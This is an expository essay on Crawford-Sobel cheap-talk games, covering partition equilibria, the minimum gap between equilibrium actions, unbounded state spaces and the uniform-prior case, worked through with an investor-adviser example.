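# Crawford-Sobel cheap-talk games and the effect of an unbounded state space on their equilibria

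## The game: an informed sender, an uninformed receiver and a known bias

A cheap-talk game is a model of advice. The sender knows a fact that matters to both parties, but the receiver, who does not know it, makes the decision. The sender can say anything without direct penalty, his words commit neither party to anything, and the receiver cannot verify them. Both parties know that they want slightly different things.

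The standard version comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and they show that in equilibrium he effectively tells the receiver only which part of that range it lies in. Many quantities on which people take advice, such as the damage from a flood or the return on a venture, have no natural upper limit, and some have no lower limit either. It therefore matters which of Crawford and Sobel's conclusions come from the conflict of interest and which come from the limits of the range.

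When Crawford and Sobel began, most economists expected cheap talk to convey nothing. In his autobiographical essay *Gray Eminence?* (2010), Crawford links that expectation to Michael Spence's 1973 paper on job-market signalling, which stressed the direct costs of sending a signal. The expectation is right for two players in pure conflict. If a message told the receiver something useful, she would gain and the sender would lose, so he would do better to say something uninformative. But Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) had made clear how much talk can achieve between players who only need to coordinate, and Crawford and Sobel wanted to know what happens between these two extremes. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey were working on the same problem. Their paper, *A two-person game of information transmission*, circulated in 1981 and was published in a journal in 2007. Kartik (2009),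 in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, credits both pairs with pioneering the approach. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof of Crawford and Sobel's main theorem and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still stands.

### The order of play

Nature draws a number x, the state, from a probability distribution that both players know, the prior. The sender sees x exactly and sends a message m from a set as large as he needs. The receiver hears m and takes an action y, which can be any number, and the game ends. Economists also call x the sender's type, so "type 0.4" means the sender who has seen the state 0.4. Only the sender has private information. The receiver knows the rules and the size of the sender's bias, but until she hears m she knows nothing about x beyond the prior.

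Suppose an investor must decide how much money to put into a project, and an adviser has studied it. Let x be the amount, in millions of dollars, that would be best for the investor. At first, she thinks every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The adviser always wants her to invest $50,000 more than is best for her, perhaps because he will help run the project and likes some slack in its budget.

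Neither the investor nor the adviser can commit to a strategy in advance. If the investor could commit to a rule for answering each message, the game would be one of delegation, and if the adviser could commit to a reporting policy before seeing x, it would be one of Bayesian persuasion. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of his MIT course that either kind of commitment makes more outcomes achievable, because it removes one player's temptation to deviate. The adviser also cannot prove his claims. In models of verifiable disclosure he can withhold evidence but not lie, whereas in a cheap-talk game he can send any message, whatever the value of x. The message does not directly affect his payoff, whether it is true or false. Kartik drops this assumption by making lying directly reduce the adviser's payoff.

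### Payoffs

The receiver's payoff is −(y − x)² and the sender's is −(y − x − b)², so her ideal action is x and his is x + b. The bias b is the same in every state, and is upward if positive and downward if negative. In the example, b = 0.05, so if the right investment is 0.40, the investor wants 0.40 and the adviser wants 0.45. Investments of 0.30 and 0.60 are equally bad for the adviser because each is 0.15 from his ideal, but the investor much prefers 0.30.

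Spending too much hurts the adviser as well as the investor, so when x is low the adviser has a reason to hold the investor back from a very high figure. Communication depends on this, because a sender who always wanted a higher action, whatever the state, would always send whichever message raised it most, and the receiver would learn nothing from it.

Crawford and Sobel's assumptions cover a wider class of payoffs than the quadratic ones. Szalay (2012), in *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders*, restates what they assumed of both players' payoff functions. In every state x, some action y is best. The payoff is strictly concave in the action (its second derivative with respect to y is negative), so it falls more and more steeply on either side of the best action. The cross-derivative with respect to y and x is positive, so a slightly higher action is worth more, or hurts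 less, in a higher state. The quadratic payoffs satisfy both derivative conditions, since for either player the second derivative is −2 and the cross-derivative is +2. Utgoff (2005), in *Credible Signaling in the "Letter of Recommendation" Game*, explains that the existence of a best action and concavity give each player a single ideal action in every state, and that the positive cross-derivative makes this ideal rise with the state.

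The cross-derivative has a further consequence for the sender. His gain from a higher action y′ over a lower action y is

(y′ − y)(2x + 2b − y − y′),

which grows with x. If one type prefers the higher action, every higher type does too, and this is what sorts the states into intervals. The general model also lets the bias vary from state to state, provided that the two ideals never coincide; a constant b is the simplest case.

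### Equilibrium

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of a reporting strategy for the sender, and a response and a set of beliefs for the receiver. Each type of sender must choose a message that leads to the action he prefers among all those he could bring about. The receiver must answer each message with the action that is best for her given what she then believes about x. After any message the sender uses, she must form her beliefs from the prior and his strategy by Bayes' rule. Messages he never uses need not give him a reason to deviate, because she can interpret each as if it were one he does use, and it then leads to an action he could already get.

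With quadratic payoffs the receiver's side of this reduces to one line. After message m her expected loss from action y splits into two terms:

E[(y − x)² | m] = Var(x | m) + (y − E[x | m])².

The first is the variance of x given m, which her action cannot change. She can reduce the second to zero by setting y = E[x | m]. Her best action is therefore the conditional mean, which is the average of the states still possible, weighted by their probabilities. If all the investor knows is that x lies between 0.4 and 1, she invests 0.7.

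It follows that in every equilibrium the average action equals the average state. The adviser always wants 50,000 dollars more than is best for the investor, but on average he gets none of that excess, because she knows his bias and allows for it when she interprets his words. The conflict makes communication less precise, which hurts them both, and the adviser's expected loss equals the investor's plus b². In Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, the sender can add noise to his information but cannot systematically fool the receiver. Crawford writes that this disappointed them, because they had hoped to learn something about lying.

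In several laboratory experiments that Crawford cites, including one by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006), senders told the truth more often and receivers were more credulous than in any equilibrium. But the results strongly supported the prediction that more information gets through when the two players' preferences are closer. The theory therefore predicts the effect of changing b better than it predicts what a particular adviser will say.

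### Messages without fixed meaning

The definition of equilibrium doesn't tie a message to its dictionary meaning. Suppose that in some equilibrium the adviser says "small" when x is below a threshold and "large" when it is above. If he swaps the two words, the investor, who knows his strategy, swaps her responses too, and both do exactly as well as before. He could also name a random figure from the upper range whenever x is above the threshold, and she would understand any such figure to mean "above". Crawford suggests that in equilibrium the receiver takes any message to mean "I like what you do when I say this", in the sense that the sender prefers her response to any he could get by saying something else.

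For this reason, economists treat two equilibria as the same if each state leads to the same action in both, even if the messages differ. Wolitzky justifies this by replacing each message with the action it produces, so that the sender in effect recommends an action and the receiver follows the recommendation. The receiver's beliefs do not change and the sender can still induce the same actions, so neither has a new reason to deviate.

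### Babbling and full revelation

A babbling equilibrium always exists. In it, the adviser says the same thing in every state or chooses his words at random, so the investor learns nothing. Her best action after any message is therefore the mean of the prior, which is 0.5 in the example. Since every message leads to the same action, the adviser has no reason to prefer one to another. The investor's expected loss is the variance of the prior, 1/12 or about 0.083. Babbling remains an equilibrium even when b = 0 and the players' interests agree.

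Full revelation is the opposite extreme, where the receiver learns the exact state and takes the action y = x. This is an equilibrium when b = 0, but not when the sender is biased. If the investor believed every report, type x could claim to be type x + b. She would then invest x + b, which is his ideal, and his loss would fall from b² to zero. With b = 0.05, an adviser who has seen 0.40 reports 0.45. The investor cannot solve this by subtracting 0.05 from every report, because she would again infer the state exactly and he would again gain by adding another 0.05. Types between 0.95 and 1 have no type x + b to imitate, but they gain by claiming to be type 1, and a single profitable deviation is enough to break an equilibrium.

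This argument depends on the range having no gaps, but the end of the range plays no part in it. Wolitzky gives an example with only four states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of 3/16. Type 0 gains by claiming to be type 1/4, since that leaves him 1/16 from his ideal instead of 3/16, so full revelation still fails. But if the bias is below 1/8, claiming to be the next type up overshoots the sender's ideal by more than honesty falls short of it, so every type prefers to tell the truth. For any given bias, full revelation stops being an equilibrium once the grid is fine enough, so it is not an equilibrium when the states form a continuum.

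In some variants of the game, the receiver has her own signal about x, which can leave both players worse off. In an example from *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024), the states 0, 1/2 and 1 are equally likely and the bias is 1/3. An uninformed receiver can learn from the sender whether the state is 0, and her expected loss is 1/24, about 0.042. If she has a fairly accurate signal, type 0 can exaggerate more safely, because the signal will pull her action back down. He stops revealing himself, so she has only her signal to go on, and her expected loss rises to 6/85, about 0.071. *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2016) finds that, in a model with discrete states, a receiver as well informed as the sender learns nothing from him, however small the bias.

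### Three kinds of state space

Crawford and Sobel drew x from the interval [0, 1], and any other finite interval gives the same game in other units. If the states fill an interval of length L, dividing every quantity by L yields states that fill an interval of length 1 and a bias of b/L. Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2020), in *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions*, study what happens when no such rescaling is available. A state space is bounded if the states fill a finite interval, one-sided if they fill a half-line such as all numbers from 0 upwards, and two-sided if they fill the whole real line. A half-line would suit a project whose right size has no ceiling; the whole line would suit an asset that the investor may either buy or sell short. (In the notation of Kazıklı and colleagues the bias carries the opposite sign, so that an upward bias is a negative b.)

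When the state space is a half-line, the direction of the bias has to be specified. Reversing the number line turns an upward bias into a downward one. This leaves a finite interval finite and the real line unchanged, but it turns a half-line that is unbounded above into one that is unbounded below.

It is tempting to squeeze the half-line into the unit interval by a curved rescaling, say x/(1 + x), and apply the original theorem there. The states fit, but the bias does not survive the change. In the new units the distance between the two players' ideals is

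b / ((1 + x)(1 + x + b)),

which shrinks towards zero as x grows. Crawford and Sobel need the ideals to differ in every state, the endpoint 1 included, so their result does not carry over by a change of units.

The prior needs more care when the range is unbounded, because its mean and variance, which always exist on a finite interval, may not exist on the real line. A Cauchy distribution, for example, has tails so thick that it has no mean. Under that prior the receiver's expected loss is infinite whatever she does, so she has no best action even when the sender babbles. Much of the theory therefore uses log-concave densities, those whose logarithm is concave on the interval where the density is positive. The normal density qualifies because its logarithm is a downward-opening parabola. The exponential and uniform densities also qualify, since their logarithms are straight lines, which are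 weakly concave. The Pareto density, often used to describe large fortunes, has a convex logarithm and so is not log-concave. On an unbounded range, the logarithm of a log-concave density must eventually fall at least as fast as some straight line, so its tails are no thicker than exponential and its mean and variance are finite.

Szalay uses another property of log-concave densities to prove that no two equilibria have the same number of actions. Suppose the receiver knows only that x lies in a certain interval. If both ends of the interval move up by the same amount, the conditional mean of x moves up by at most that amount. It moves up by exactly that amount under a uniform prior and by less under a normal one.

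Babbling is still an equilibrium without the interval [0, 1], as long as the prior has a finite variance, and full revelation still fails. The open questions concern the equilibria between those extremes. Kazıklı and colleagues ask whether the bias still limits the number of different actions in an equilibrium once the states are unbounded, whether that number can be infinite, whether each number of actions occurs in only one equilibrium, and whether both players still gain from having more actions.

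## Why a biased sender's messages must be coarse

In equilibria between babbling and full revelation, the adviser tells the investor something about x but not everything. If the bias b is constant and positive, then in every such equilibrium the types that induce any given action form an interval, and any two different induced actions are at least 2b apart. Both facts can be proved by comparing just two actions, without assuming a highest or lowest state.

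### How the states sort into intervals

Take any equilibrium. In Wolitzky's terminology, a type induces an action if he sends, with positive probability, a message that the receiver answers with that action. Suppose that some types induce an action u and others a higher action v. The sender's loss is the squared distance between the action and his ideal, x + b, so he prefers whichever of the two is nearer to x + b. He is indifferent only if his ideal lies exactly halfway between them, which is true of a single type t:

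t + b = (u + v)/2.

Suppose the receiver takes action u after one message and a higher action v after another, and let t be the sender type whose ideal action is midway between them. Types above t have ideal actions closer to v and strictly prefer it, while types below t strictly prefer u. Since every type can send every message, no type above t induces u and no type below t induces v.

The types that induce a given action therefore form an interval. Suppose types 0.2 and 0.6 both induced u while type 0.4 induced some other action. If that action were higher than u, type 0.4 would like it at least as much as u, so type 0.6 would strictly prefer it and would not induce u. If it were lower, type 0.2 would strictly prefer it and would not induce u.

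Allowing the sender to randomise changes very little. At most two available actions can be equally close to his ideal, one on each side, so only a boundary type can be indifferent between actions. The receiver never randomises, because the conditional mean is her only best action. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, therefore restrict attention to pure strategies without loss of generality.

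In the investment example, with b = 0.05 and x uniform between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser says "small" when x is below 0.40 and "large" when it is above. The investor then invests 0.20 or 0.70, the means of the two intervals. When x is 0.40, the adviser's ideal investment is 0.45, exactly halfway between the two, so he is indifferent. When x is 0.41, his ideal is 0.46, which is 0.24 from the larger investment and 0.26 from the smaller, so he says "large". Given those two investments, the investor would like him to switch words at 0.45, where her own ideal is halfway between them. His bias therefore makes the boundary too low by b, and she allows for this by investing less on hearing "large" than she would if he switched at 0.45.

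### The minimum gap

Full revelation also satisfies the interval property, with each interval containing a single state, so the property alone does not make messages coarse. Equilibrium actions must also lie some distance apart, which rules out full revelation.

The receiver's action u is the average of the states in which the sender induces it. All of those states are at or below t, so u is at most t. Rearranging the equation for the boundary type gives

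v − u = 2b + 2(t − u) ≥ 2b.

In the example the gap is 0.50, the sum of 2b = 0.10 and twice the distance from 0.20 to 0.40. If the bias is downward, the higher action v is at least t and v − u = 2|b| + 2(v − t), so the gap is again at least 2|b|.

If two of the investor's actions are too close together, some type will switch messages. Suppose the investor answers one message with 0.40 and another with 0.46. Since 0.40 is the average of the states behind the first message, at least one type who sends it has a state of 0.40 or more. His ideal action is at least 0.45, which is closer to 0.46 than to 0.40, so he would send the other message. He would keep sending the first message only if the next action up were at least 0.50, which is as far above 0.45 as 0.40 is below it.

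The gap can equal 2b exactly, but only if every type that induces the lower action is at the boundary. Chen and colleagues mention a case in which type 0 reveals himself and is indifferent between doing so and joining the interval above. With a uniform prior on [0, 1] and a bias of 1/4, type 0 could induce the action 0 while every other type induced 1/2. They set such equilibria aside because a single type has probability zero and can join his neighbours without materially changing the equilibrium.

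Because actions must be a minimum distance apart, intervals must also have a minimum width. If u, v and w are three neighbouring actions, the boundaries on either side of v are (u + v)/2 − b and (v + w)/2 − b. The interval between them is (w − u)/2 wide, which is at least 2b because u and w are at least 4b apart. In the example, an interval with neighbours on both sides must cover at least $100,000.

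The adviser cannot reveal x exactly even over a short interval of states, because the investor's answers there would be arbitrarily close together. He also cannot blur his information smoothly, for example by reporting x plus a small random error. If the investor's estimate of x rose continuously with his report, he could always obtain a slightly higher investment by reporting a slightly higher figure. Crawford and Sobel describe the sender as introducing noise into his signal, but he has to do this by reporting only which interval contains x.

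The adviser gains nothing on average from this vagueness. *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici, 2015) shows that he would reveal everything if he could commit to a reporting rule before seeing x, because his expected loss is always the receiver's plus b². He would be better off without the temptation to exaggerate that makes his messages coarse.

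### Counting the actions

Crawford and Sobel's Lemma 1 goes further than a minimum gap and concludes that an equilibrium on [0, 1] has only finitely many actions. Here the bound does its work. Every action is an average of states between 0 and 1, so it lies between 0 and 1 as well. If there are N actions, the N − 1 gaps between them take up at least 2b each, and so

N ≤ 1 + 1/(2b).

With b = 0.05 this allows at most eleven actions, though an equilibrium in this example can have no more than three. On a half-line or the whole line, the same calculation gives no upper limit, because there is always room for another action 2b further on.

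As Chen and colleagues restate their Theorem 1, an equilibrium has at most N* actions, and for every whole number from 1 to N* at least one equilibrium has exactly that many. To find these equilibria, one chooses a first boundary above 0. The type at that boundary must be indifferent between the actions on either side, which determines where the second interval ends. No other type then wants to switch between those two actions, since higher types prefer the higher action and lower types the lower one. Indifference at the second boundary determines the third in the same way, and a choice of first boundary yields an equilibrium if one of the later boundaries falls exactly on 1.

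In Utgoff's account of the proof, this construction ends because there is a minimum gap between actions. If successive boundaries could crowd together, the actions between them could too, which the minimum gap rules out. The boundaries must therefore keep advancing, and they use up [0, 1] after finitely many steps. On a half-line unbounded above, they can advance forever. The condition that the last boundary must fall on 1 also disappears, so some other condition has to determine which sequences of boundaries are equilibria.

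Wolitzky says the error that Kono and Kandori corrected is in the claim that if an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with N − 1. The error does not affect the minimum gap.

The range of the receiver's actions limits how many different actions an equilibrium can have, and the range of states matters only because it limits the range of actions. Suppose that x can be any number from 0 upwards, but the investor's ideal investment is x/(1 + x), which levels off as x grows, and the adviser's ideal is always 0.05 more than hers. If both still have quadratic losses, all equilibrium investments lie between 0 and 1 and any two are at least 0.10 apart, so there are again at most eleven. Although the state space is unbounded, treating x/(1 + x) as the state turns this into the earlier bounded game, because the bias is constant when measured in those units. When the investor's ideal is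 x itself, the same relabelling does not give a constant bias.

### A bias that varies with the state

The bound has its other use in Crawford and Sobel's general model, where the bias may vary as long as it is never zero.

Write yR(x) for the receiver's ideal action in state x and yS(x) for the sender's. Let u and v again be two induced actions, with u the lower, and let t be a type who is indifferent between them. The sender's payoff is strictly concave in the action, so his ideal must lie between two actions that he likes equally, and yS(t) is therefore between u and v. The receiver's ideal rises with the state. Since she chooses u for states at or below t and v for states at or above it, yR(t) must also lie between u and v, possibly at one end. Both ideals fit between the two actions, so

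v − u ≥ |yS(t) − yR(t)|.

Two actions are therefore at least as far apart as the players' ideals in the boundary state. For a constant bias, the minimum gap is b, half the bound from the earlier argument. The earlier bound is larger because quadratic loss is symmetric, so the sender's ideal is the midpoint of the two actions, whereas concavity alone guarantees only that it lies somewhere between them.

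A single minimum gap for the whole equilibrium requires that the distance between the ideals not come arbitrarily close to zero. On [0, 1] it cannot, because the distance is a continuous function of x that is never zero, and a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval attains its minimum. That minimum is a positive number ε, and any two actions are at least ε apart. Wolitzky assumes such an ε from the start, which loses no generality on [0, 1].

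It matters that the state space is closed as well as bounded. On [0, 1), a bias of 0.05(1 − x) is always positive but has no smallest value. Adding the endpoint would not help, because the bias would be zero there, violating Crawford and Sobel's assumption. A bias that is upward in some states and downward in others must also pass through zero, and *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011) reports that the number of actions may then be unlimited even on [0, 1].

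On an unbounded state space, one has to assume a positive lower bound on the distance between the two ideals, which the closed interval guaranteed. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider states with no upper limit, such as the future price of a property. They state that every equilibrium is still a partition equilibrium if the two ideals are at least some fixed δ > 0 apart in every state. They omit the proof as an immediate extension of Crawford and Sobel's lemma. The inequality above supplies the main step, since its derivation does not require x to be bounded, and it makes δ a minimum gap for the entire line. A constant bias satisfies the condition with δ = |b|.

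Now let the adviser's bias fade as the project grows. Suppose x can be any number from 0 upwards and the bias in state x is

b(x) = 0.05/(1 + x).

The sender wants $50,000 too much on the smallest projects, $5,000 too much when the right investment, x, is $9 million, and only $500 too much when it is $99 million. His ideal investment still rises with x and never equals the investor's. But the gap between them falls below any positive δ when x is large enough, so the condition of Kartik and colleagues fails.

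The gap argument still works on any bounded range. With quadratic losses, two neighbouring actions are at least 2b(t) apart, where t is the boundary type between them. If both actions are at most T, then t is below T and the bias is greater than 0.05/(1 + T), so the actions are at least 0.1/(1 + T) apart. Among investments of up to $9 million, the gap is at least $10,000, so there can be at most 901 different investments. Up to $99 million, the gap is at least $1,000, and there can be at most 99,001. Any bounded range therefore contains only finitely many actions, but no single minimum gap holds everywhere.

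In this example the equilibria are partitions even though the uniform condition fails, and the adviser cannot reveal any interval of states exactly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for this result. Without it, the gap argument no longer sets a fixed limit on precision, so messages about very large projects could be extremely fine. A fading bias could weaken the result further if the investor's ideal action also levelled off, since infinitely many actions might then accumulate just below its upper limit.

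### Any prior on the line

The proof of the gap uses the prior only to place the average of a set of states at or below the highest of them, which is true for any distribution whose average exists. Sarıtaş and colleagues state that for quadratic losses, a constant nonzero bias and a real-valued state with any probability distribution, every equilibrium is equivalent to one in which the sender reports an interval, apart from exceptions of probability zero. They write the bias with the opposite sign, which leaves the minimum gap of 2|b| unchanged. They also show that the result requires the state to be a single number, since a linear reporting rule can be an equilibrium when the state is a vector.

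If a distribution puts all its weight on separate points, an interval can contain just one possible state. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the states 0, 1/2 and 1 are equally likely and the bias b is between 0 and 1/4. Full revelation is an equilibrium here, as it is on Wolitzky's grid of four states with a small enough bias, because the actions are 1/2 apart and 2b is less than 1/2. They also describe an equilibrium in which types 0 and 1/2 pool and induce 1/4 while type 1 induces 1. Those actions are 3/4 apart, so the minimum gap alone would permit a bias of up to 3/8, but the equilibrium needs a bias below 1/8 because type 1/2 would otherwise rather claim to be type 1. The minimum gap is thus necessary but not sufficient for a set of actions to belong to an equilibrium.

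Separate states also allow an equilibrium with infinitely many actions. Let x be a count with no upper limit, such as the number of claims an insurer will receive next year, and let the bias be 0.3. The bias is less than half the distance between neighbouring states, so full revelation is again an equilibrium, with every whole number as an action. The lack of an upper limit only makes the number of actions infinite.

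When the states form a continuum, the minimum gap of 2b between actions makes the set of equilibrium actions countable, meaning that the actions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The line can be divided into pieces of length 2b, each including its left end but not its right. Two actions in the same piece would be less than 2b apart, so each piece contains at most one. Since the pieces can be numbered, so can the actions. The minimum gap also makes the actions isolated points, with only finitely many in any finite range. Countability alone does not guarantee this, since the fractions are countable and yet there is always another fraction between any two.

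Kazıklı and colleagues start from this result to study unbounded states. Removing the bound lifts the ceiling on the number of intervals but leaves the minimum gap between actions in place. An equilibrium on a half-line or the whole line may therefore have infinitely many intervals, but full revelation of a continuum remains impossible because it would need an action at every point. Whether equilibria with very many intervals exist depends on whether all the boundary types can be indifferent at once. This depends on the prior, which determines the average state in each interval.

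## How many intervals fit into a bounded state space

In the investment example, the minimum gap would allow eleven intervals, but only three fit. The exact number is the most intervals for which every boundary type can be indifferent at the same time, given that the receiver responds to each message with the average of the states in which it is sent.

### The equilibrium conditions

Suppose an equilibrium has N intervals. Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the boundaries between them in increasing order, with t₀ = 0 at the bottom and the last boundary equal to 1. Let yᵢ be the receiver's action when x lies between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ. Then

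yᵢ = E[x | tᵢ₋₁ < x < tᵢ] for every interval, and

tᵢ + b = (yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁)/2 for every boundary between two intervals.

Kazıklı and colleagues treat this as a game of quantisation, the engineering term for rounding a continuous signal to a limited set of values. The sender chooses the boundaries of the cells, and the receiver chooses the value that represents each cell. When b = 0, the two conditions are those engineers use to look for the best set of cells.

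An equilibrium with N intervals has 2N − 1 unknowns, the N actions and the N − 1 inner boundaries, and they must satisfy 2N − 1 equations. A solution is an equilibrium if its boundaries are in increasing order. No type then gains by skipping several intervals, so this needs no separate check. A type in the fifth interval, for example, lies above the first four inner boundaries, so he prefers the fifth action to the fourth, the fourth to the third, and so on down. The same reasoning applies to the actions above his.

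### The uniform prior

If every state from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average of an interval is its midpoint. Write wᵢ for the width of the i-th interval. The boundary tᵢ is then wᵢ/2 above the action below it and wᵢ₊₁/2 below the action above it. The sender's ideal is b higher than the boundary, so its distances from the two actions are wᵢ/2 + b and wᵢ₊₁/2 − b. These are equal only if

wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ + 4b.

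Each interval is therefore 4b wider than the one below. The boundary type wants a higher action than the receiver would choose for him, so he is indifferent between the two messages only if the higher action overshoots his ideal by enough, which requires a wide interval above him. With a downward bias, each interval is 4|b| narrower than the one below.

The same recursion appears in *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026), where the two players' ideals also depend, to different degrees, on an estimate of a second quantity. The bias is a multiple of that estimate, so each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias.

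The widths must add up to 1. Since they are w₁, w₁ + 4b, w₁ + 8b and so on,

N·w₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1, so w₁ = 1/N − 2(N − 1)b.

The lowest interval has a positive width only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. When that holds, there is exactly one equilibrium with N intervals, and when it fails there is none. For two intervals the condition is b < 1/4, so at any bias of 1/4 or more only babbling is left. When b is exactly 1/4 the lower of two intervals would have zero width, which is the special case from the last section where type 0 alone reveals himself. (Utgoff gives the maximum as ½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded down. That formula counts the zero-width interval, but otherwise agrees with the condition above.)

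A bias of 0.1 allows at most two intervals, 0.01 allows seven and 0.001 allows 22. When b is small, the maximum is close to 1/√(2b), so dividing b by 100 allows only about ten times as many intervals. The minimum gap of 2b between neighbouring actions would suggest 51 intervals at b = 0.01. This is too many because the gap under a uniform prior is actually wᵢ + 2b, which is close to 2b only at the bottom of the state space and grows by 4b at every step.

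### The investment example in full

With b = 0.05, 2N(N − 1)b is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four. Four intervals would need widths of at least 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than the state space's length of 1. With three intervals, the first has width w₁ = 1/3 − 0.2 ≈ 0.133, and each of the others is 0.2 wider than the one before, giving 0.333 and 0.533.

| The adviser reports that x is | Width | The investor invests |
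|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| between 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| between 0.467 and 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

An adviser who has seen 0.133 would like an investment of 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300. One who has seen 0.467 would like 0.517, which is halfway between 0.300 and 0.733. The investor learns the best size of a small project to within about $133,000, but for a large project she learns only that the best size lies in the upper $533,000 of the range.

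Her expected loss is the variance of x that remains after the message. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has variance w²/12, and x falls in that interval with probability w, so the interval contributes w³/12. The three contributions add up to

(0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³)/12 = 0.0159.

With three messages from the adviser, the decision maker's expected loss is 0.0159, about four-fifths less than the 0.0833 under babbling. The equilibrium with two intervals and a boundary at 0.40 gives a loss of 0.0233. In the three-interval equilibrium, the widest interval accounts for most of the remaining loss, 0.0126 of the 0.0159.

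A general formula comes from writing each width as the average width 1/N plus a deviation. The deviations are 4b apart and symmetric around zero, so they sum to zero and so do their cubes, while their squares sum to 4b²N(N² − 1)/3. Cubing the widths, adding them and dividing by 12 then gives

receiver's loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The term 1/(12N²) is the loss from N equal intervals, which would be the equilibrium if the adviser had no bias. The other term is the cost of unequal widths. It grows with N, so one might expect that too many intervals could do harm. But subtracting the loss with N + 1 intervals from the loss with N leaves

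(2N + 1)/12 × [1/(N²(N + 1)²) − 4b²],

which is positive exactly when 2N(N + 1)b is less than 1. That is also the condition for an equilibrium with N + 1 intervals to exist. Under a uniform prior, then, an extra interval always helps the receiver if it fits at all. It helps the sender by the same amount, because his expected loss is hers plus b².

At the threshold, the bracket is zero. As the bias falls through 1/24, or about 0.042, a fourth interval appears at the bottom of the range, starting from zero width, and the investor's loss at that threshold is 0.0139 with or without it. The loss in the equilibrium with the most intervals therefore changes continuously with the bias, even though the number of intervals jumps.

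### Whether there is room for one more

Under the uniform prior, the condition 2N(N + 1)b < 1 is equivalent to w₁ > 4b, so the width of the lowest interval is enough to determine whether another would fit. With b = 0.05, the critical width is 0.2. The lowest interval has width 1 under babbling and 0.4 with two intervals, so another fits in both cases. With three intervals, its width is 0.133, so a fourth does not fit.

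This test also determines whether type 0 would rather prove his type. His ideal action is b, but in equilibrium he gets w₁/2. If he could prove that x = 0, the receiver would choose 0, which is b away from his ideal. He prefers that to w₁/2 if w₁/2 > 2b, that is, if w₁ > 4b. Chen and colleagues show that one direction of this equivalence holds for all the priors and payoffs in Crawford and Sobel's model with an upward bias. If type 0 would do better by revealing himself than in an equilibrium with N intervals, then an equilibrium with N + 1 intervals exists.

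With quadratic losses, babbling is not the only equilibrium if the prior mean μ is more than 2b. At a trial boundary t between two intervals, the sender's ideal action is t + b. When t is close to 0, the receiver's two actions are close to 0 and μ, so their midpoint is about μ/2, which is above the sender's ideal of about b. When t is close to 1, the actions are close to μ and 1, so their midpoint is below the sender's ideal of about 1 + b. At some t in between, the midpoint equals the sender's ideal, which gives an equilibrium with two intervals. The threshold of 1/4 in the uniform case is thus half the prior mean. An adviser with a bias of 0.3 could still say something credible if the investor's prior mean were 0.7.

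### An equilibrium for every number up to the maximum

In the uniform case, the formula for w₁ is enough to prove Crawford and Sobel's Theorem 1, that equilibria exist for every number of intervals from 1 to a maximum, N*. Without a formula, one has to find the equilibria by trial, using a shooting argument. The version below assumes quadratic losses, a constant upward bias and a continuous density that is positive throughout the state space.

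As before, the construction starts from a first boundary, a, and the sender's indifference at each boundary determines the next one. Type a is indifferent only if the next action is 2(a + b) − y₁. The average of the states between a and a trial second boundary rises continuously with that boundary, so at most one position gives the required action. The construction stops when the average of all the remaining states is below the required action. Let K(a) be the number of boundaries placed, including a.

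In the investment example, the i-th boundary is at i·a + 0.1·i(i − 1). Three boundaries fit if a is at most 0.133, two if a is above 0.133 but at most 0.40, and only one if a is above 0.40. The last boundary falls exactly on 1 when a is 0.133, 0.40 or 1, and these values give the three equilibria. At any other a, some states remain above the last boundary. The receiver's action for those states would be too low to keep the boundary type indifferent, so that type would switch to the message sent for those states.

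For other priors the boundaries follow no simple formula, but K behaves the same way. As long as the last boundary is below 1, a small change in a shifts the boundaries slightly without changing their number. If the last boundary is exactly 1, a small change in a may push it out of the range, which reduces K by one. The change cannot add a boundary, because the action after a boundary just below 1 would have to exceed that boundary by at least 2b, and the receiver never chooses an action above 1. So K changes only in steps of one, and only at values of a that give an equilibrium.

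As a rises from a value where K equals its maximum, N*, to 1, where K is 1, K must take every whole number in between. For any N from 2 to N*, the last boundary is exactly on 1 at the largest a for which K is at least N, because K drops just beyond that point. Since K drops by only one, the equilibrium there has exactly N intervals. Babbling is the equilibrium for N = 1.

Kono and Kandori repaired the proof of this step from N intervals to N − 1. Their correction, published 39 years after the original, includes a counterexample to statements in the old proof. The uniform results do not depend on this step, since the formula for w₁ produces each equilibrium directly.

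Ignoring the direction of the bias can easily lead to an error at this step. If the adviser's bias is downward, with b = −0.05, and the construction still starts from 0, each width is 0.2 smaller than the one before. If a is 0.41, the widths are 0.41, 0.21 and 0.01, and K is 3. If a is 0.40, the third width is zero and K is 2. K has changed, but the last boundary is near 0.6 rather than 1, so there is no equilibrium at this point. Utgoff, in an account of the original proof, assumes only that the two players' ideals differ in every state, and still concludes that the last boundary is at 1 wherever K changes. When the bias is constant and downward, reversing the number line and starting from the other end fixes the problem.

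### Condition (M)

Theorem 1 leaves open how many equilibria there are with a given number of intervals, and which of them is best. Crawford and Sobel answer both questions under an additional monotonicity assumption, which they call condition (M). The condition holds if, whenever two sequences of boundaries start from the same point and satisfy the indifference condition at every step, the sequence with the higher first boundary also has the higher boundary at every later step.

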